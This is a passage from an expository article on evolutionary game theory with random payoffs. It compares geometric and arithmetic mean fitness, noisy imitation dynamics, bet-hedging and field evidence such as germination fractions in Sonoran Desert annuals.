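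Noise can also create stable cycles in games with three strategies. In some versions of rock-paper-scissors, where each strategy beats one other and loses to the third, a population without noise swings ever closer to using just one strategy, then the next. With moderate noise, it settles into a regular cycle that keeps all three. The classical replicator equation cannot produce a stable cycle with three strategies.

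### The effect of the copying rule

Learners need not choose role models in proportion to fitness. Under pairwise comparison, a learner looks at one random individual and is more likely to copy it the larger its payoff advantage. The cooperators' expected gain is then proportional to

x(1 − x)(eʸ − 1)/(eʸ + 1)

Reversing the sign of y reverses the sign of this expression without changing its size. In the example where cooperators are 10 per cent of the population and their fitness is double or half the defectors', the expected change is +0.03 after a good shock and −0.03 after a bad one. The two changes cancel, so noise favours neither strategy. Wang and colleagues found that noise has no effect under this rule, which is why they don't regard their result as simply a storage effect.

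If fitness is linear in payoff, noise favours the strategy less exposed to it instead of the rarer one, provided all exposures are positive.

Mertikopoulos and Viossat model imitation differently. In their "imitation of success", a player looks at a random other player and copies that player's strategy at a rate proportional to its payoff. Their population is infinite and responds as a whole to each shock, so the random swings don't average out. With two strategies, the equation for a strategy's share x is

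dx = x(1 − x)[(v₁ − v₂)dt + σ dW]

where v₁ and v₂ are the mean payoffs, dW is a random shock, and σ² is the sum of the two strategies' noise variances. Noise doesn't change the expected share, but it does change the expected logarithm of x/(1 − x), which grows at the rate

v₁ − v₂ − (1/2 − x)σ²

The noise term has the same form as in Wang and colleagues' equation but the opposite sign, so noise now favours the more common strategy. Suppose a strategy's share, x, is 10 per cent, the mean payoffs are equal, and each shock changes the share by ±0.5x(1 − x). After one good shock and one bad one, the share falls to 8.3 per cent if the good shock comes first, or 8.1 per cent if the bad one does.

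Mertikopoulos and Viossat show that a form of pairwise comparison leads to the same equation. So the copying rule alone doesn't determine the effect of noise. It also matters how much of the population updates under each shock:

| How learners choose | Few update per shock | The population responds as a whole |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to exponential fitness | Noise favours the rarer strategy | No effect |
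| Pairwise comparison | No effect | Noise favours the commoner strategy |

In the top right cell, choosing in proportion to exponential fitness helps the rarer strategy as much as persistent random payoff swings hurt it, so the two effects cancel.

### Can a worse strategy survive?

A strategy is dominated if another earns more whatever the rest of the population does. Without noise, the replicator equation always eliminates dominated strategies. Mertikopoulos and Viossat prove that, under noisy imitation of success, a dominated strategy is certain to die out if its payoff disadvantage always exceeds half the sum of the two strategies' noise variances. If the disadvantage is smaller, the dominated strategy may take over.

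Suppose defectors always earn 1 more than cooperators, and each strategy has a noise variance of 2. The disadvantage of 1 is then less than half the summed variance, which is 2. Solving the equation for the probability that defectors take over gives:

| Defectors' initial share | Probability that they take over |
|---|---|
| 1% | 13% |
| 10% | 40% |
| 50% | 82% |

In Fudenberg and Harris's biological model, the defectors would be certain to win, because the two half-variance corrections cancel. When all strategies have the same mean payoff, only the least noisy survive in the biological model, whereas under imitation of success only one strategy survives, and each strategy's chance of being that one equals its initial share, however noisy it is.

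Imitators can avoid such mistakes by comparing payoffs accumulated since the start. A constant advantage then grows in proportion to time, while the accumulated noise grows only with the square root of time. In the example above, defectors lead by an average of 100 after 100 units of time, with a standard deviation of 20. Mertikopoulos and Viossat show that when imitators compare payoffs this way, dominated strategies die out at any noise level.

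Individuals can also learn from experience without copying anyone. In exponential learning, a player keeps a running total of what each strategy would have earned, and chooses strategies with probabilities proportional to the exponentials of these totals. *The emergence of rational behavior in the presence of stochastic perturbations* (Mertikopoulos and Moustakas, 2009) compares this process with Fudenberg and Harris's biological model and finds that only the biological model requires a correction to the payoffs. Exponential learning needs none because the logarithm of the ratio of two strategies' probabilities is the difference between their totals, and noise adds nothing to this difference on average. *On the robustness of learning in games with stochastically perturbed payoff observations* (Bravo and Mertikopoulos, 2014) concludes that the origin of the noise is crucial to long-run behaviour.

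### A resource that reacts to play

In all these models, the environment fluctuates independently of what the population does. *Fluctuating resource availability stabilizes coexistence beyond the oscillatory tragedy of the commons* (Chen, Guan and Wu, 2026) applies Wang and colleagues' noise term to a shared resource that cooperators restore and defectors deplete. Defectors have the higher payoff when the resource is abundant, so they spread until it becomes scarce. Cooperators then have the higher payoff, so they spread and restore it.

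Let n be the abundance of the resource, between 0 and 1. It changes at the rate

dn/dt = εn(1 − n)[θx − (1 − x)]

where ε sets the speed of the feedback and θ is how fast cooperators restore the resource relative to how fast defectors deplete it. Abundance is steady when cooperators make up a share 1/(1 + θ) of the population. The amount that individuals can actually use fluctuates around n, because weather and other conditions affect how easy the resource is to reach.

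In one example, defecting in a rich environment has the same advantage as cooperating in a poor one. Without noise, the strategies and the resource cycle forever, with an amplitude that depends on their starting values. Any amount of noise in the equation damps the cycles until both settle at a steady level. If θ = 1, the steady share of cooperators is one half, which is also where the noise term pulls the population.

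In a harder case, the cycles without noise grow until the system spends long periods close to its extremes, such as a depleted resource with almost no cooperators. Noise stabilises the mix only above a critical level. With θ = 1 and s = 0.1, the paper's formula gives a critical standard deviation of about 0.68 in the available resource, whose normal range is 0 to 1. At the steady abundance of 3/7, noise this strong puts the available amount below zero or above one nearly half of the time. The model allows such values, but they have no obvious physical meaning for a resource such as fish or grass.

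Simulations with 40,000 individuals also showed smaller oscillations under stronger noise. But noise does not stabilise every system of this kind. In games that switch between a Prisoner's Dilemma and its reverse, Chen and colleagues can guarantee a stabilising effect only when θ is between 1/3 and 3. Outside that range, whether noise stabilises the system depends on the payoffs.

### What carries over to social learning

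The geometric mean rule holds only if the whole population responds to each shock and strategies gain shares in proportion to payoff, but the equilibria derived from it apply more widely. A strategy is a stochastic Nash equilibrium exactly when no alternative's payoff, divided by the strategy's own, averages more than 1. Under gradual turnover, two pure types coexist when each type's payoff, divided by the population's, averages 1. If fitness equals payoff, these two conditions give the same mixtures.

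The Stag Hunt with unreliable stags is an example. Suppose that some individuals always hunt hare and the others always hunt stag, and that learners choose role models in proportion to payoff, a few at a time. Treating the stag hunters' tiny payoff in bad periods as zero gives:

| Share of hare hunters | Their average payoff relative to the population | Direction of change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.42 | Up |
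| 0.2 | 1 | None |
| 0.3 | 0.92 | Down |
| 0.5 | 1 | None |
| 0.6 | 1.07 | Up |

The population settles at 20 per cent hare hunters, or at 100 per cent if more than half are hare hunters at the start. Under complete turnover, only mixed strategies could reach the equilibrium at 20 per cent. This correspondence partly answers a question Wang and colleagues leave open, which is how the equilibria of their equation relate to evolutionarily stable strategies.

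But these equilibria are no longer strict. When all residents hunt hare 20 per cent of the time, every rare mutant does equally well, because the arithmetic mean of its relative payoff is exactly 1. Selection restores the 20 per cent only after the population's overall mix has shifted away from it, much as at a classical mixed ESS.

Under pairwise comparison, only the arithmetic mean of the payoff difference matters, as in the classical theory, provided that a few learners update at a time and copy with a probability proportional to that difference. The population then ends up all hunting stag if it starts with fewer than 5/9 hare hunters, and all hunting hare if it starts with more. Predicting which equilibrium a group of imitators will reach therefore requires knowing how they choose whom to copy and how many of them switch before conditions change.

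## When does the arithmetic mean decide after all?

The arithmetic mean can decide best replies when turnover is slow, even if every shock hits the whole population. It can also decide them under several other conditions, most commonly when shocks hit individuals separately.

### Individual risk

Suppose a mother lays two eggs and each nest floods with probability 1/2, which kills every egg in it. If she puts both eggs in one nest, she has two survivors or none. If she uses two nests that flood independently, she has two survivors with probability 1/4, one with probability 1/2 and none with probability 1/4. She averages one survivor either way, but the second plan halves the variance, from 1 to 0.5.

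Starrfelt and Kokko (2012), in *Bet-hedging*, use this example to show that spreading eggs across nests gives much less protection than it seems to. In a large population, the nests' luck averages out within each season, so both strategies leave about one survivor per mother. Selection then favours the single nest if building a second one reduces a mother's reproductive success even slightly.

### Partly shared risk

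Many risks are partly shared. A dry summer hurts most plants, but those in damp hollows may do well. In *Evolution in a variable environment*, Frank and Slatkin (1990) dealt with such cases by splitting the variance of a strategy's average payoff into the variance each individual faces and the correlation between individuals.

Let each of n carriers have a payoff with mean μ and variance σ², and let ρ be the correlation between the payoffs of any two carriers in the same generation. The sum of their payoffs has variance nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of their average:

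σ²/n + (1 − 1/n)ρσ²

As n grows, the first term vanishes and the second approaches ρσ². Putting this into the earlier approximation for the geometric mean gives

geometric mean ≈ μ − ρσ²/(2μ)

This is the formula for fully shared risk when ρ = 1, and it reduces to the arithmetic mean when ρ = 0. Frank (2011), in *Natural selection. I. Variable environments and uncertain returns on investment*, explains the result in terms of sample size, because however many carriers there are, their average is no steadier than that of 1/ρ independent ones.

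For the growth factors 0.6 and 1.5, the formula gives 1.05 − 0.096ρ. Growth turns to decline when ρ exceeds about 0.52:

| Correlation between individuals | Approximate long-run growth factor |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.050 |
| 0.25 | 1.026 |
| 0.5 | 1.002 |
| 0.75 | 0.978 |
| 1 | 0.954 |

The exact threshold depends on how the correlation arises. If every generation is either good or bad and individuals match it with a fixed probability, the threshold is 0.51. If everyone shares one draw in some generations and draws separately in the others, it is 0.48.

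The correlation between individuals' payoffs also affects which mutants can invade. A mutant that earns either 5 or 0.5 dies out among residents that always earn 2 if all its carriers get the same payoff in each generation. But if good and bad generations are equally likely, and each carrier has a fixed probability of getting the payoff that matches its generation (5 in a good one, 0.5 in a bad one), the mutant can invade once the correlation falls below 0.70.

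A mixed strategy lowers this correlation. Starrfelt and Kokko illustrate this with plants in a climate where wet and dry years are equally likely. A wet-year specialist has a payoff of 1 in wet years and 0.6 in dry years, while a dry-year specialist has 0.58 in wet years and 1 in dry years. The best mixed strategy produces dry-year plants 44 per cent of the time. The payoff variance for an individual plant is slightly higher than for a pure wet-year specialist, at 0.042 rather than 0.040. But the correlation between carriers falls from 1 to about 0.01, which raises the geometric mean from 0.775 to 0.795.

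### One decision or many

Fluctuations in payoff can also average out within an individual's lifetime. Haaland, Wright and Ratikainen (2019) simulated this in *Bet-hedging across generations can affect the evolution of variance-sensitive strategies within generations*. In populations of up to 5,000, individuals chose between a constant payoff of 1.8 and a variable one that was equally likely to be 0.2 or 3.8. The variable payoff has the higher arithmetic mean, 2, but its geometric mean is only 0.87. A gene set the probability of choosing the variable payoff, and each individual added up its payoffs over one, two, five or ten decisions before reproducing.

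The simulations also varied the "grain" of the environment. At a grain of 1, everyone who chose the variable option got the same result, while at a grain of 0 each individual's result was independent. At a grain g in between, an individual's result matched the general conditions with probability (1 + g)/2, which makes the correlation between two individuals' results g².

After 2,000 seasons, populations almost always chose the variable payoff when the grain was 0 or 0.25, however many decisions they made. At higher grains, populations with few decisions strongly favoured the constant payoff, while those with ten still chose the variable one nearly every time.

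The best-reply condition for mixtures accounts for this pattern. At a grain of 1 it gives:

| Decisions before reproduction | Geometric mean per decision, always variable | Best probability of choosing the variable payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 1.32 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 1.78 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 1.91 | 0.99 |

With a single decision, always choosing the variable payoff is best up to a grain of about 0.35. The best probability of choosing it then falls to 0.47 at a grain of 0.5 and 0.20 at 0.75.

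Haaland and colleagues got nearly the same results when half the adults survived each season as when none did. This fits the earlier finding that gradual turnover changes which pure types can invade but leaves the equilibrium mixture unchanged.

In a second version of the model, individuals also differed in their energy reserves, and those with low reserves could gamble on a variable food source. The cautious strategy did well only when individuals made one or perhaps two decisions and both their reserves and their luck were highly correlated across individuals. Haaland and colleagues conclude that the arithmetic mean is usually adequate for daily foraging, where an animal makes many small choices. The geometric mean matters more when the same conditions affect everyone and the decision is rare, such as when to migrate or how many eggs to lay.

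### Payoffs that are already growth rates

The choice of mean also depends on what the numbers in the payoff matrix measure. If they are offspring numbers, they multiply over generations. Many models instead treat payoffs as growth rates and take their exponential to get fitness, the factor by which a type reproduces. Ashcroft, Altrock and Galla (2014), in *Fixation in finite populations evolving in fluctuating environments*, call this a common natural choice. For a payoff π that varies between generations,

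geometric mean of e^π = exp(E ln e^π) = e^E(π)

Comparing strategies by geometric mean fitness is then the same as comparing them by arithmetic mean payoff.

Taking the logarithm of each payoff only changes the scale. The mutant that earned 5 or 0.5 now has a payoff of 1.61 or −0.69, which average 0.46. Residents that earned 2 now have a payoff of 0.69, so the mutant still loses.

For mixed strategies, it matters whether a model averages the carriers' payoffs before or after taking the exponential. If each carrier's own payoff determines its number of offspring, the earlier mutant that takes the risk with probability one third has a long-run growth rate of 0.75, which beats the residents' 0.69. If the model instead averages the payoffs first, the mutant's growth rate is only 0.61, between those of the two pure strategies.

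In the second kind of model, long-run growth is linear in the mixing probability, as is expected logarithmic utility, so the classical theory applies to mean payoffs. This model makes sense if each individual makes many choices and its growth depends on their total payoff, but not if each individual makes a single choice for life, such as when a seed germinates.

### Weak selection

In many models, the game makes only a small difference to reproduction. An individual with payoff π has fitness 1 + sπ, where s is the strength of selection. For small s,

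E ln(1 + sπ) ≈ s E(π) − ½s² E(π²)

The effect of the mean payoff is proportional to the selection strength s, but the penalty for variance is proportional to s². Halving s therefore halves the advantage of a higher mean and cuts the penalty for variance to a quarter. In this sense weak selection filters out noise, as Li and colleagues argued in 2019.

For example, suppose a risky strategy has a payoff of 1.2 or −0.8 with equal probability and a steady one always has a payoff of 0.1. The risky strategy has the higher mean, 0.2, but much more variance:

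| Strength of selection, s | Geometric mean fitness, risky | Fitness, steady | Favoured strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.663 | 1.100 | Steady |
| 0.5 | 0.980 | 1.050 | Steady |
| 0.1 | 1.0151 | 1.0100 | Risky |
| 0.01 | 1.0020 | 1.0010 | Risky |

The preference switches at s ≈ 0.21. If the two strategies had the same mean payoff, however, the steadier one would be better at any strength of selection.

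Noise can still matter under weak selection if it is large compared with the mean payoffs. Kroumi and Lessard (2022), in *Average abundancy of cooperation in multi-player games with random payoffs*, assume that the mean and the variance of payoffs are equally small. The standard deviation is then much larger than the mean. For example, if the mean and the variance are both 0.01, the standard deviation is 0.1.

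Their model describes cooperators and defectors in a finite population in which one individual at a time is replaced and mutation keeps reintroducing both strategies. Steadier payoffs for cooperators, or more variable ones for defectors, raise the cooperators' average share. In a public goods game, where cooperators give up some of their own payoff to benefit the rest of their group, that share never exceeds one half under constant payoffs and weak selection, but random payoffs can push it higher.

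This requires considerable noise. In groups of two with rare mutation, if only the payoff of a defector who meets another defector fluctuates, the variance of that payoff must be more than four times the mean cost of cooperating. For a mean cost of 0.01, the standard deviation must exceed 0.2, which is twenty times the cost. The conditions are stricter in larger groups.

### Small populations

Even individual risk doesn't average out completely in a finite population. Starrfelt and Kokko give a condition, due to Gillespie, for which of two types is more likely to take over when all risk is individual and mean payoffs are close to 1. In a population of N, the favoured type is the one with the higher value of

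μ − σ²/N

With 1,000 mothers, the lower variance of using two nests is worth 0.5/1,000, or 0.0005 of an offspring. A second nest isn't worth building if it reduces a mother's average number of offspring by more than this.

When mutants share the same risk, their average share of the population can rise even though their long-run growth rate is negative. If mutants that earn 5 or 0.5 make up 1 per cent of a population whose residents earn 2, their share after one generation averages 1.36 per cent, although they die out in the long run.

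Frank's formula for the average change shows why rarity helps. If payoffs are close to 1 and the two types' luck is unrelated, type 1's share q₁ rises on average when

μ₁ − q₁ρ₁σ₁² > μ₂ − q₂ρ₂σ₂²

The share of a type's own variance that counts against it rises from almost none when the type is rare to nearly all when it is common. When the two types are equally common, the formula compares their approximate geometric means.

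Frank argues that the slogan "selection maximises geometric mean fitness" is misleading as often as it is helpful, partly because of this dependence on frequency. The objection is fair for predicting the next generation, but the long-run result still holds for very large populations, and Frank accepts that the type with the higher geometric mean is more likely to take over. In a small population, though, one run of good luck can be enough for a type to take over permanently.

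Proulx and Day found a case in which this changes the outcome. In their model, organisms such as corals or trees compete for a fixed number of sites, and strategies with higher fecundity have lower survival. Under constant conditions, a single strategy, A, resists every mutant. When survival varies randomly from year to year, there is a second such strategy under the geometric mean test, B, which rare A mutants cannot invade.

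But the equation for the mutants' average share is linear in the random factor, so only the factor's arithmetic mean matters. On average, the share of A mutants in a B population still rises, as it would under constant conditions. A single A mutant is therefore more likely to take over than a mutant with no effect on reproduction, whose chance is 1/N.

Proulx and Day simulated 30 competing strategies with recurring mutation. After 10,000 generations, most individuals in populations of 1,000 played A regardless of the starting strategy, but in populations of 10,000 the starting strategy still made a difference. The geometric mean explains why a large population can stay at B for a very long time, but populations that do switch mostly move to A because of the average change in share. In very large populations, a switch may take too long to matter.

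Song and Zhang (2023), in *Effective fitness under fluctuating selection with genetic drift*, object to the geometric mean for another reason. In one simulation with 1,000 individuals, a mutant had a relative fitness of 1.01 until it reached 99 per cent of the population and 0.9 after that. The mutant took over, although its geometric mean fitness over its history was 0.9936. The low fitness had little effect because chance outweighs selection when nearly all individuals are of one type.

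They propose "effective fitness", which is based on how much selection changes a mutant's share in each generation and summarizes such a history better. The example is still consistent with the invasion test, which uses the mutant's fitness while it is rare. That fitness was 1.01, so the test correctly predicted that the mutant could spread.

If environments last for many generations, a finite population may reach an outcome that could not be predicted from any average of payoffs. Ashcroft and colleagues studied a game that switches between two versions, one favoring the rarer type and the other favoring the more common type. A single mutant can be more likely to take over when the game switches than in either version alone. The first version helps the mutant while it is rare, and a switch to the second can help it take over once it is common.

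### Finite horizons

The type with the higher geometric mean eventually wins, but this can take many generations. If a type that always earns 1 and a type that earns 0.6 or 1.5 start in equal numbers, it takes about 200 generations until the steady type is ahead with probability 95 per cent. If the difference in long-run growth rates were a tenth as large and the noise the same, it would take about 20,000. Lande's example, which Autzen and Okasha cite, is a case of this kind.

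*Adaptive Bet-Hedging Revisited* (Tal and Tran, 2020) examines a contest between two lineages that live through the same sequence of environments. A lineage wins if it is the larger one after a set number of generations and has not gone extinct on the way. In this contest, the best reply depends on the rival and on the number of generations, and it is often not the strategy with the highest long-run growth rate.

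But Tal and Tran found that, as long as extinction risk is low, this growth-maximising strategy is the only symmetric equilibrium in pure strategies for any horizon. "Pure" here means that a lineage commits to one mixing probability.

The result relies on random starting sizes. In one example, the first environment occurs with probability 0.594 and the growth-maximising strategy produces the type suited to it 60 per cent of the time. If both lineages started at the same size, a rival that produced this type 61 per cent of the time would be slightly larger after one generation with probability 0.594. When starting sizes are random, such a small lead has almost no effect on which lineage is larger.

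If extinction is ignored, the mean payoff ratio shows why this works over any number of generations. Let r be the rival's growth over the whole contest divided by that of the growth-maximising lineage, and draw each starting size independently and uniformly between zero and twice the average. The rival then wins with probability r/2 if r is at most 1, and 1 − 1/(2r) if r is above 1. Both are at most r/2. The same ratio for a single generation averages at most 1, so if generations are independent, r also averages at most 1, and no rival can win more than half the time.

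This supports the geometric mean over short periods too, but only for contests that reward being ahead. A gene's expected number of copies after ten generations still depends on the arithmetic mean.

### Payoffs drawn once and then fixed

In some research on random payoffs, chance determines the payoff matrix only once, and the population then plays the same game permanently. *Equilibrium Statistics and Stability in Random Two-Population and Three-Population Evolutionary Games* (Song, Duong and Han, 2026) describes this as "variation across games rather than temporal noise".

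Payoffs don't fluctuate within any one population, so ordinary Nash and ESS analysis applies to each draw. Randomness only determines how often each kind of game occurs. If the four payoffs of a two-strategy game are drawn independently from the same normal distribution, half of all games have a dominant strategy, a quarter have a stable mixture, as in the Hawk-Dove game, and a quarter have two stable pure strategies, as in the Stag Hunt.

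Song and colleagues calculate such probabilities for two populations that interact both within and between themselves. With independent normal payoffs, about 22 per cent of games have an equilibrium at which both populations contain both strategies, and it is stable in a quarter of those games. In *Evolutionary dynamics with random payoff matrices*, Duong and Han (2024) survey results for larger groups. With two strategies and d players interacting at a time, the expected number of mixed equilibria is close to √((d − 1)/2) when d is large, or about five for groups of 51.

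In the Hawk-Dove game, the outcome depends on whether the payoffs are drawn once or in every generation. Suppose the resource is worth 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability, and the injury cost is 1.5. If the value is drawn once, a population ends up with either one third Hawks or only Hawks. If it is drawn again in every generation, the stochastic Nash equilibrium is a mixture that plays Hawk about 60 per cent of the time. Duong and Han describe some one-time draws as "fluctuating environments", so readers have to check when the payoffs in a model are drawn before deciding which theory applies.

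### Which mean applies

| Assumption | What to compare | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fully shared fluctuations, complete turnover, very large population | Geometric mean payoff | Growth compounds over generations |
| Individual risk, very large population | Arithmetic mean payoff | Luck averages out within each generation |
| Partly shared risk | Approximately μ − ρσ²/(2μ) | Only the shared part of the variance remains |
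| Many independent decisions before reproduction | Close to the arithmetic mean payoff | Luck averages out within each life |
| Payoffs are growth rates | Arithmetic mean payoff | The logarithm cancels the exponential |
| Weak selection, moderate noise, unequal means | Arithmetic mean payoff | The cost of variance shrinks faster than the difference in means |
| Slow turnover, copying in proportion to payoff | Arithmetic mean of relative payoff | Each shock changes the population only slightly |
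| Small population | Probability of taking over | A lucky run can be permanent |
| Short horizon | Probability of being ahead, or expected numbers | The average logarithm has not yet settled |
| Payoffs drawn once | Payoffs in the game actually drawn | Nothing fluctuates within a population |

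## Do real organisms play geometric-mean best replies?

Evidence from living organisms bears on two claims. The first is that natural selection favours strategies with high geometric mean growth, even when their arithmetic mean is lower. The second is that organisms are at an equilibrium of a game, where a strategy's success depends on what others do. Evidence for the first claim doesn't establish the second, because an organism can hedge against bad years without being at such an equilibrium.

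### Does selection favour steadier growth?

*Fluctuating natural selection accounts for the evolution of diversification bet hedging* (Andrew Simons, 2009) tested the first claim in a field study of *Lobelia inflata*, a plant that flowers once and dies. Its seeds germinate at widely spread times. Simons controlled when seeds germinated and measured their survival, covering 70 intervals over five seasons. The best time to germinate differed greatly from season to season, and he found these differences large enough to account for the spread that individual plants show. His results fit the geometric mean rule, but he compared an existing trait with measured selection and did not observe the trait evolve.

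Beaumont, Gallie and colleagues (2009), in *Experimental evolution of bet hedging*, observed hedging evolve. They grew 12 lines of the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* for 16 rounds, alternating between still and shaken broth. Each round ended when a line produced a colony that looked different from the one that had started the round. They then started the next round from a single colony of the new type and discarded everything else.

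For the first eight rounds, new types arose by mutation. In the ninth, two of the 12 lines produced bacteria that switch at random between having and lacking a capsule, a coating around the cell. These bacteria could form opaque or translucent colonies, so they could always produce a different form, and they lasted through the remaining seven rounds. None of the control lines, which had to keep the ancestral appearance, evolved switching. When the team restarted selection from one of the switchers but ignored the variants produced by switching, new mutants replaced it every time.

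In that line, a single mutation caused the switching, but eight earlier mutations had made it more likely to evolve. When the team repeated one round of the experiment, switching evolved in 3 of 36 cultures founded by the switcher's immediate ancestor and in none of 138 founded by the original strain.

However, the experiment doesn't distinguish between the two means. A lineage that kept its old form scored zero at every transfer, so its arithmetic and geometric means were both zero. Founding each round from one colony also removed the usual disadvantage of hedging, that some offspring are poorly suited to present conditions. Beaumont and colleagues note that, without this bottleneck, faster-growing bacteria that didn't switch would have eliminated the switcher.

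*Bet Hedging in Yeast by Heterogeneous, Age-Correlated Expression of a Stress Protectant* sets a stricter standard. It requires hedging to lower the arithmetic mean and raise the geometric mean. A demonstration also needs genetically identical cells, unpredictable changes in conditions and reversible switching. The *Pseudomonas* switchers do switch reversibly, since lines restarted twice in succession from a single cell produced both forms each time, but the conditions changed in a fixed order rather than unpredictably.

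In genetically identical yeast, slow-growing cells are more likely to survive heat, so whether a mixture of fast and slow growers has a higher geometric mean than either type alone depends on how often heat strikes. Biologists often use the term "bet-hedging" more loosely. *Decoding the spatiotemporal heterogeneity of bacterial virulence gene expression using single-cell approaches*, a 2026 review, applies it to *Yersinia pseudotuberculosis*, bacteria that switch a regulator of infection genes on in some cells and off in others, which prepares the population for different stages of an infection. But the usefulness of both states does not show that the mixture grows faster in the long run than either state alone.

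A decisive experiment would need a case in which the two means disagree. For example, a coin toss could set the conditions in each generation, so that a mutant earns either 5 or 0.5 among residents that always earn 2.

### The evolutionarily stable germination fraction

The best case for the second claim is germination in desert annuals, which live for one season and survive between seasons only as seeds. In Cohen's original model, a seed's prospects depended only on the weather. In a real desert, seedlings also compete for water and space, so the payoff of germinating depends on how many other seeds germinate. Stephen Ellner's *ESS germination strategies in randomly varying environments. I. Logistic-type models* (1985) treats germination as a contest between plant types that differ in the fraction of their seeds germinating each year.

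Cuello, Gremer and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting evolutionarily stable strategies from functional responses of Sonoran Desert annuals*, use a model of this kind. Let n be the number of seeds per square metre of soil and g the fraction that germinates. In year t, an uncrowded seedling produces Kₜ seeds, of which a fraction s_new survives to the next autumn. Crowding divides this yield by 1 + agn, where a measures the strength of competition. A dormant seed survives the year with probability s_old. The two pure strategies are therefore to germinate, with payoff

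Yₜ = Kₜ s_new / (1 + agnₜ)

and to wait, with payoff s_old. A rare mutant whose seeds germinate with probability m has the long-run growth rate

E ln[mYₜ + (1 − m)s_old]

Crowding keeps the residents' growth rate at zero, so the fraction g is evolutionarily stable if every m other than g gives a negative growth rate. This is the condition for a strong stochastic Nash equilibrium, except that the payoffs depend on seed density as well as the mix of strategies. If g lies between 0 and 1, the payoffs of germinating and waiting, each divided by the residents' growth factor in the same year, must both average 1.

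Competition can considerably change the best fraction of seeds to germinate. In the earlier example from Cohen's model, where half of all years fail and dormant seeds survive with probability 0.8, that fraction is about 46 per cent. Suppose instead that crowding is so strong that the total seed crop is the same in every good year, however many seeds germinate. Solving the condition above then gives a stable fraction of about 33 per cent. At that fraction, a dormant seed's relative payoff is 1.49 in failed years and averages 0.51 in good ones. Crowding reduces what a germinating seed gains in a good year, so a seed gives up less by staying dormant.

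According to *Germination variation facilitates the evolution of seed dormancy*, competition also makes seedlings' yields vary even if only the germinating fraction changes from year to year, because seedlings are crowded in some years and sparse in others. This variation favours more dormancy. Without competition, variable germination alone has no such effect.

### Predictions and observations in the Sonoran Desert

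Researchers have followed winter annuals at Tumamoc Hill in Tucson, Arizona, since 1982. *Within-and among-year germination in Sonoran Desert winter annuals* (Gremer, Kimball and Venable, 2016) describes the method. After every autumn and winter rain, observers map each new seedling, then follow it until it dies and count its seeds. Since the 1989–90 season they have also taken soil cores after germination has ended to count the seeds that stayed dormant. The germination fraction is the number of seedlings divided by the total number of seedlings and dormant seeds. Its average over years ranges from 9 to 69 per cent among 12 species.

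In *Bet hedging in desert winter annual plants* (2014), Jennifer Gremer and Lawrence Venable used these records to predict the best germination fraction for each of the 12 species, with and without competition. Only the predictions that included competition matched the observed fractions well. This is the strongest evidence that the plants' behaviour fits an equilibrium between competitors and not just a hedge against the weather.

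Dormancy in the copepod *Diaptomus sanguineus*, a small crustacean, provides similar evidence. The species keeps a long-lived pool of dormant eggs in Bullhead Pond, Rhode Island. A model based on field and laboratory measurements correctly predicts this pool when it includes crowding, but without crowding it predicts that every egg should hatch at its first opportunity.

In the 2016 study, Gremer and colleagues also let the timing of germination within a season evolve. They simulated 1,500 years at a time by drawing at random from the observed years. Whenever a rare mutant had a higher geometric mean growth rate than the residents, it replaced them, and this continued until no mutant could invade. The predicted strategies again matched the observed ones well.

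Cuello and colleagues asked how much rainfall alone could explain. For ten of the species, they estimated from 30 years of data how rain affects the chance of producing any seeds and the number of seeds produced. Five of the species show how much the plants differ:

| Species | Yearly survival of dormant seeds | Effect of doubling the rain on seed yield, if the plants reproduce | Observed germination fraction |
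|---|---|---|---|
| *Monoptilon bellioides* | 0.27 | × 1.7 | 0.67 |
| *Erodium texanum* | 0.58 | × 2.6 | 0.69 |
| *Stylocline micropoides* | 0.46 | × 5.0 | 0.39 |
| *Schismus barbatus* | 0.51 | × 5.2 | 0.19 |
| *Evax multicaulis* | 0.83 | × 2.5 | 0.09 |

*Evax* seeds survive best in the soil, and the fewest of them germinate. *Schismus* seeds survive no better than those of *Erodium texanum*, but their yield depends much more on rain, and far fewer of them germinate. The theory predicts the direction of both differences.

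Across the ten species, the predicted fractions explained 69 per cent of the variance in the observed ones, about 29 per cent more than Gremer and Venable's predictions did. But the predictions were usually too high, and their errors were larger overall than those of Gremer and Venable's. Predictions can explain much of the variance even if they are all too high, because explained variance measures how well they track differences between species. Cuello and colleagues suggest that the plants hedge against risks missing from the model, such as seed predators, disease and competition from other species.

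Ten species is also a small sample, and it contains fewer than ten independent cases because related species have similar fractions. The two *Erodium* species have fractions of 0.66 and 0.69, and the two *Plantago* species have 0.54 and 0.48.

### Other explanations for the same pattern

The Desert Laboratory's *bet hedging seed banks* page reports that species with more variable reproduction have lower germination fractions, and concludes that delayed germination is a hedge. *Partial protection from fluctuating selection* points out that the cause could run the other way. A species that already has a large seed bank can withstand large swings in seedling success, so mutations that increase those swings can spread. Comparing species at one site can't show whether the large seed bank or the variable reproduction came first.

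Seeds may also respond to cues. Gremer and colleagues compared plants whose germination varied from year to year as it did in the field with hypothetical plants that always germinated at the average fraction. The plants that varied did substantially better, so the seeds must to some extent germinate more in years that turn out well. They do this imperfectly, so hedging is still useful. But a seed that responds to cues has a different germination probability for each cue, so one average fraction does not fully describe its strategy.

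Some of this variation may be a response to crowding. *Can seeds predict their future?* (2005) reports that in four desert annuals, seeds from a year with a large crop germinated less than seeds from a drought year. Seeds from a large crop will have many competitors, so waiting could benefit them even if the next year's weather were known.

### How long a record is needed?

Thirty years is long for an ecological study but too short to estimate the frequency of good years precisely. In the example of Cohen's model, 30-year records contain 15 good years on average, but more than a third would by chance contain at most 12 or at least 18. Estimating the odds from 12 or 18 good years would give a predicted germination fraction of 35 or 57 per cent respectively, instead of the 46 per cent predicted from the true odds.

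Rare disasters are harder still, because they can dominate the geometric mean without appearing in the data. In the Stag Hunt with unreliable stags, pure stag hunting stops being a best reply to itself once more than about one generation in 670 is bad. At that frequency, about 96 per cent of 30-generation records would contain no bad generation. Records that miss the bad generations make hedging look less useful than it is. Cuello and colleagues name the short rainfall record as one limit of their predictions.

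Measurement error has the opposite effect. If observers count only a few plants each year, the estimated yields will vary even when the true yield is constant. *Fluctuating selection*, a review of selection in natural populations, found that selection varied over time by more than its average strength in most of the cases it collected, but it warns that sampling error may have inflated many of these estimates.

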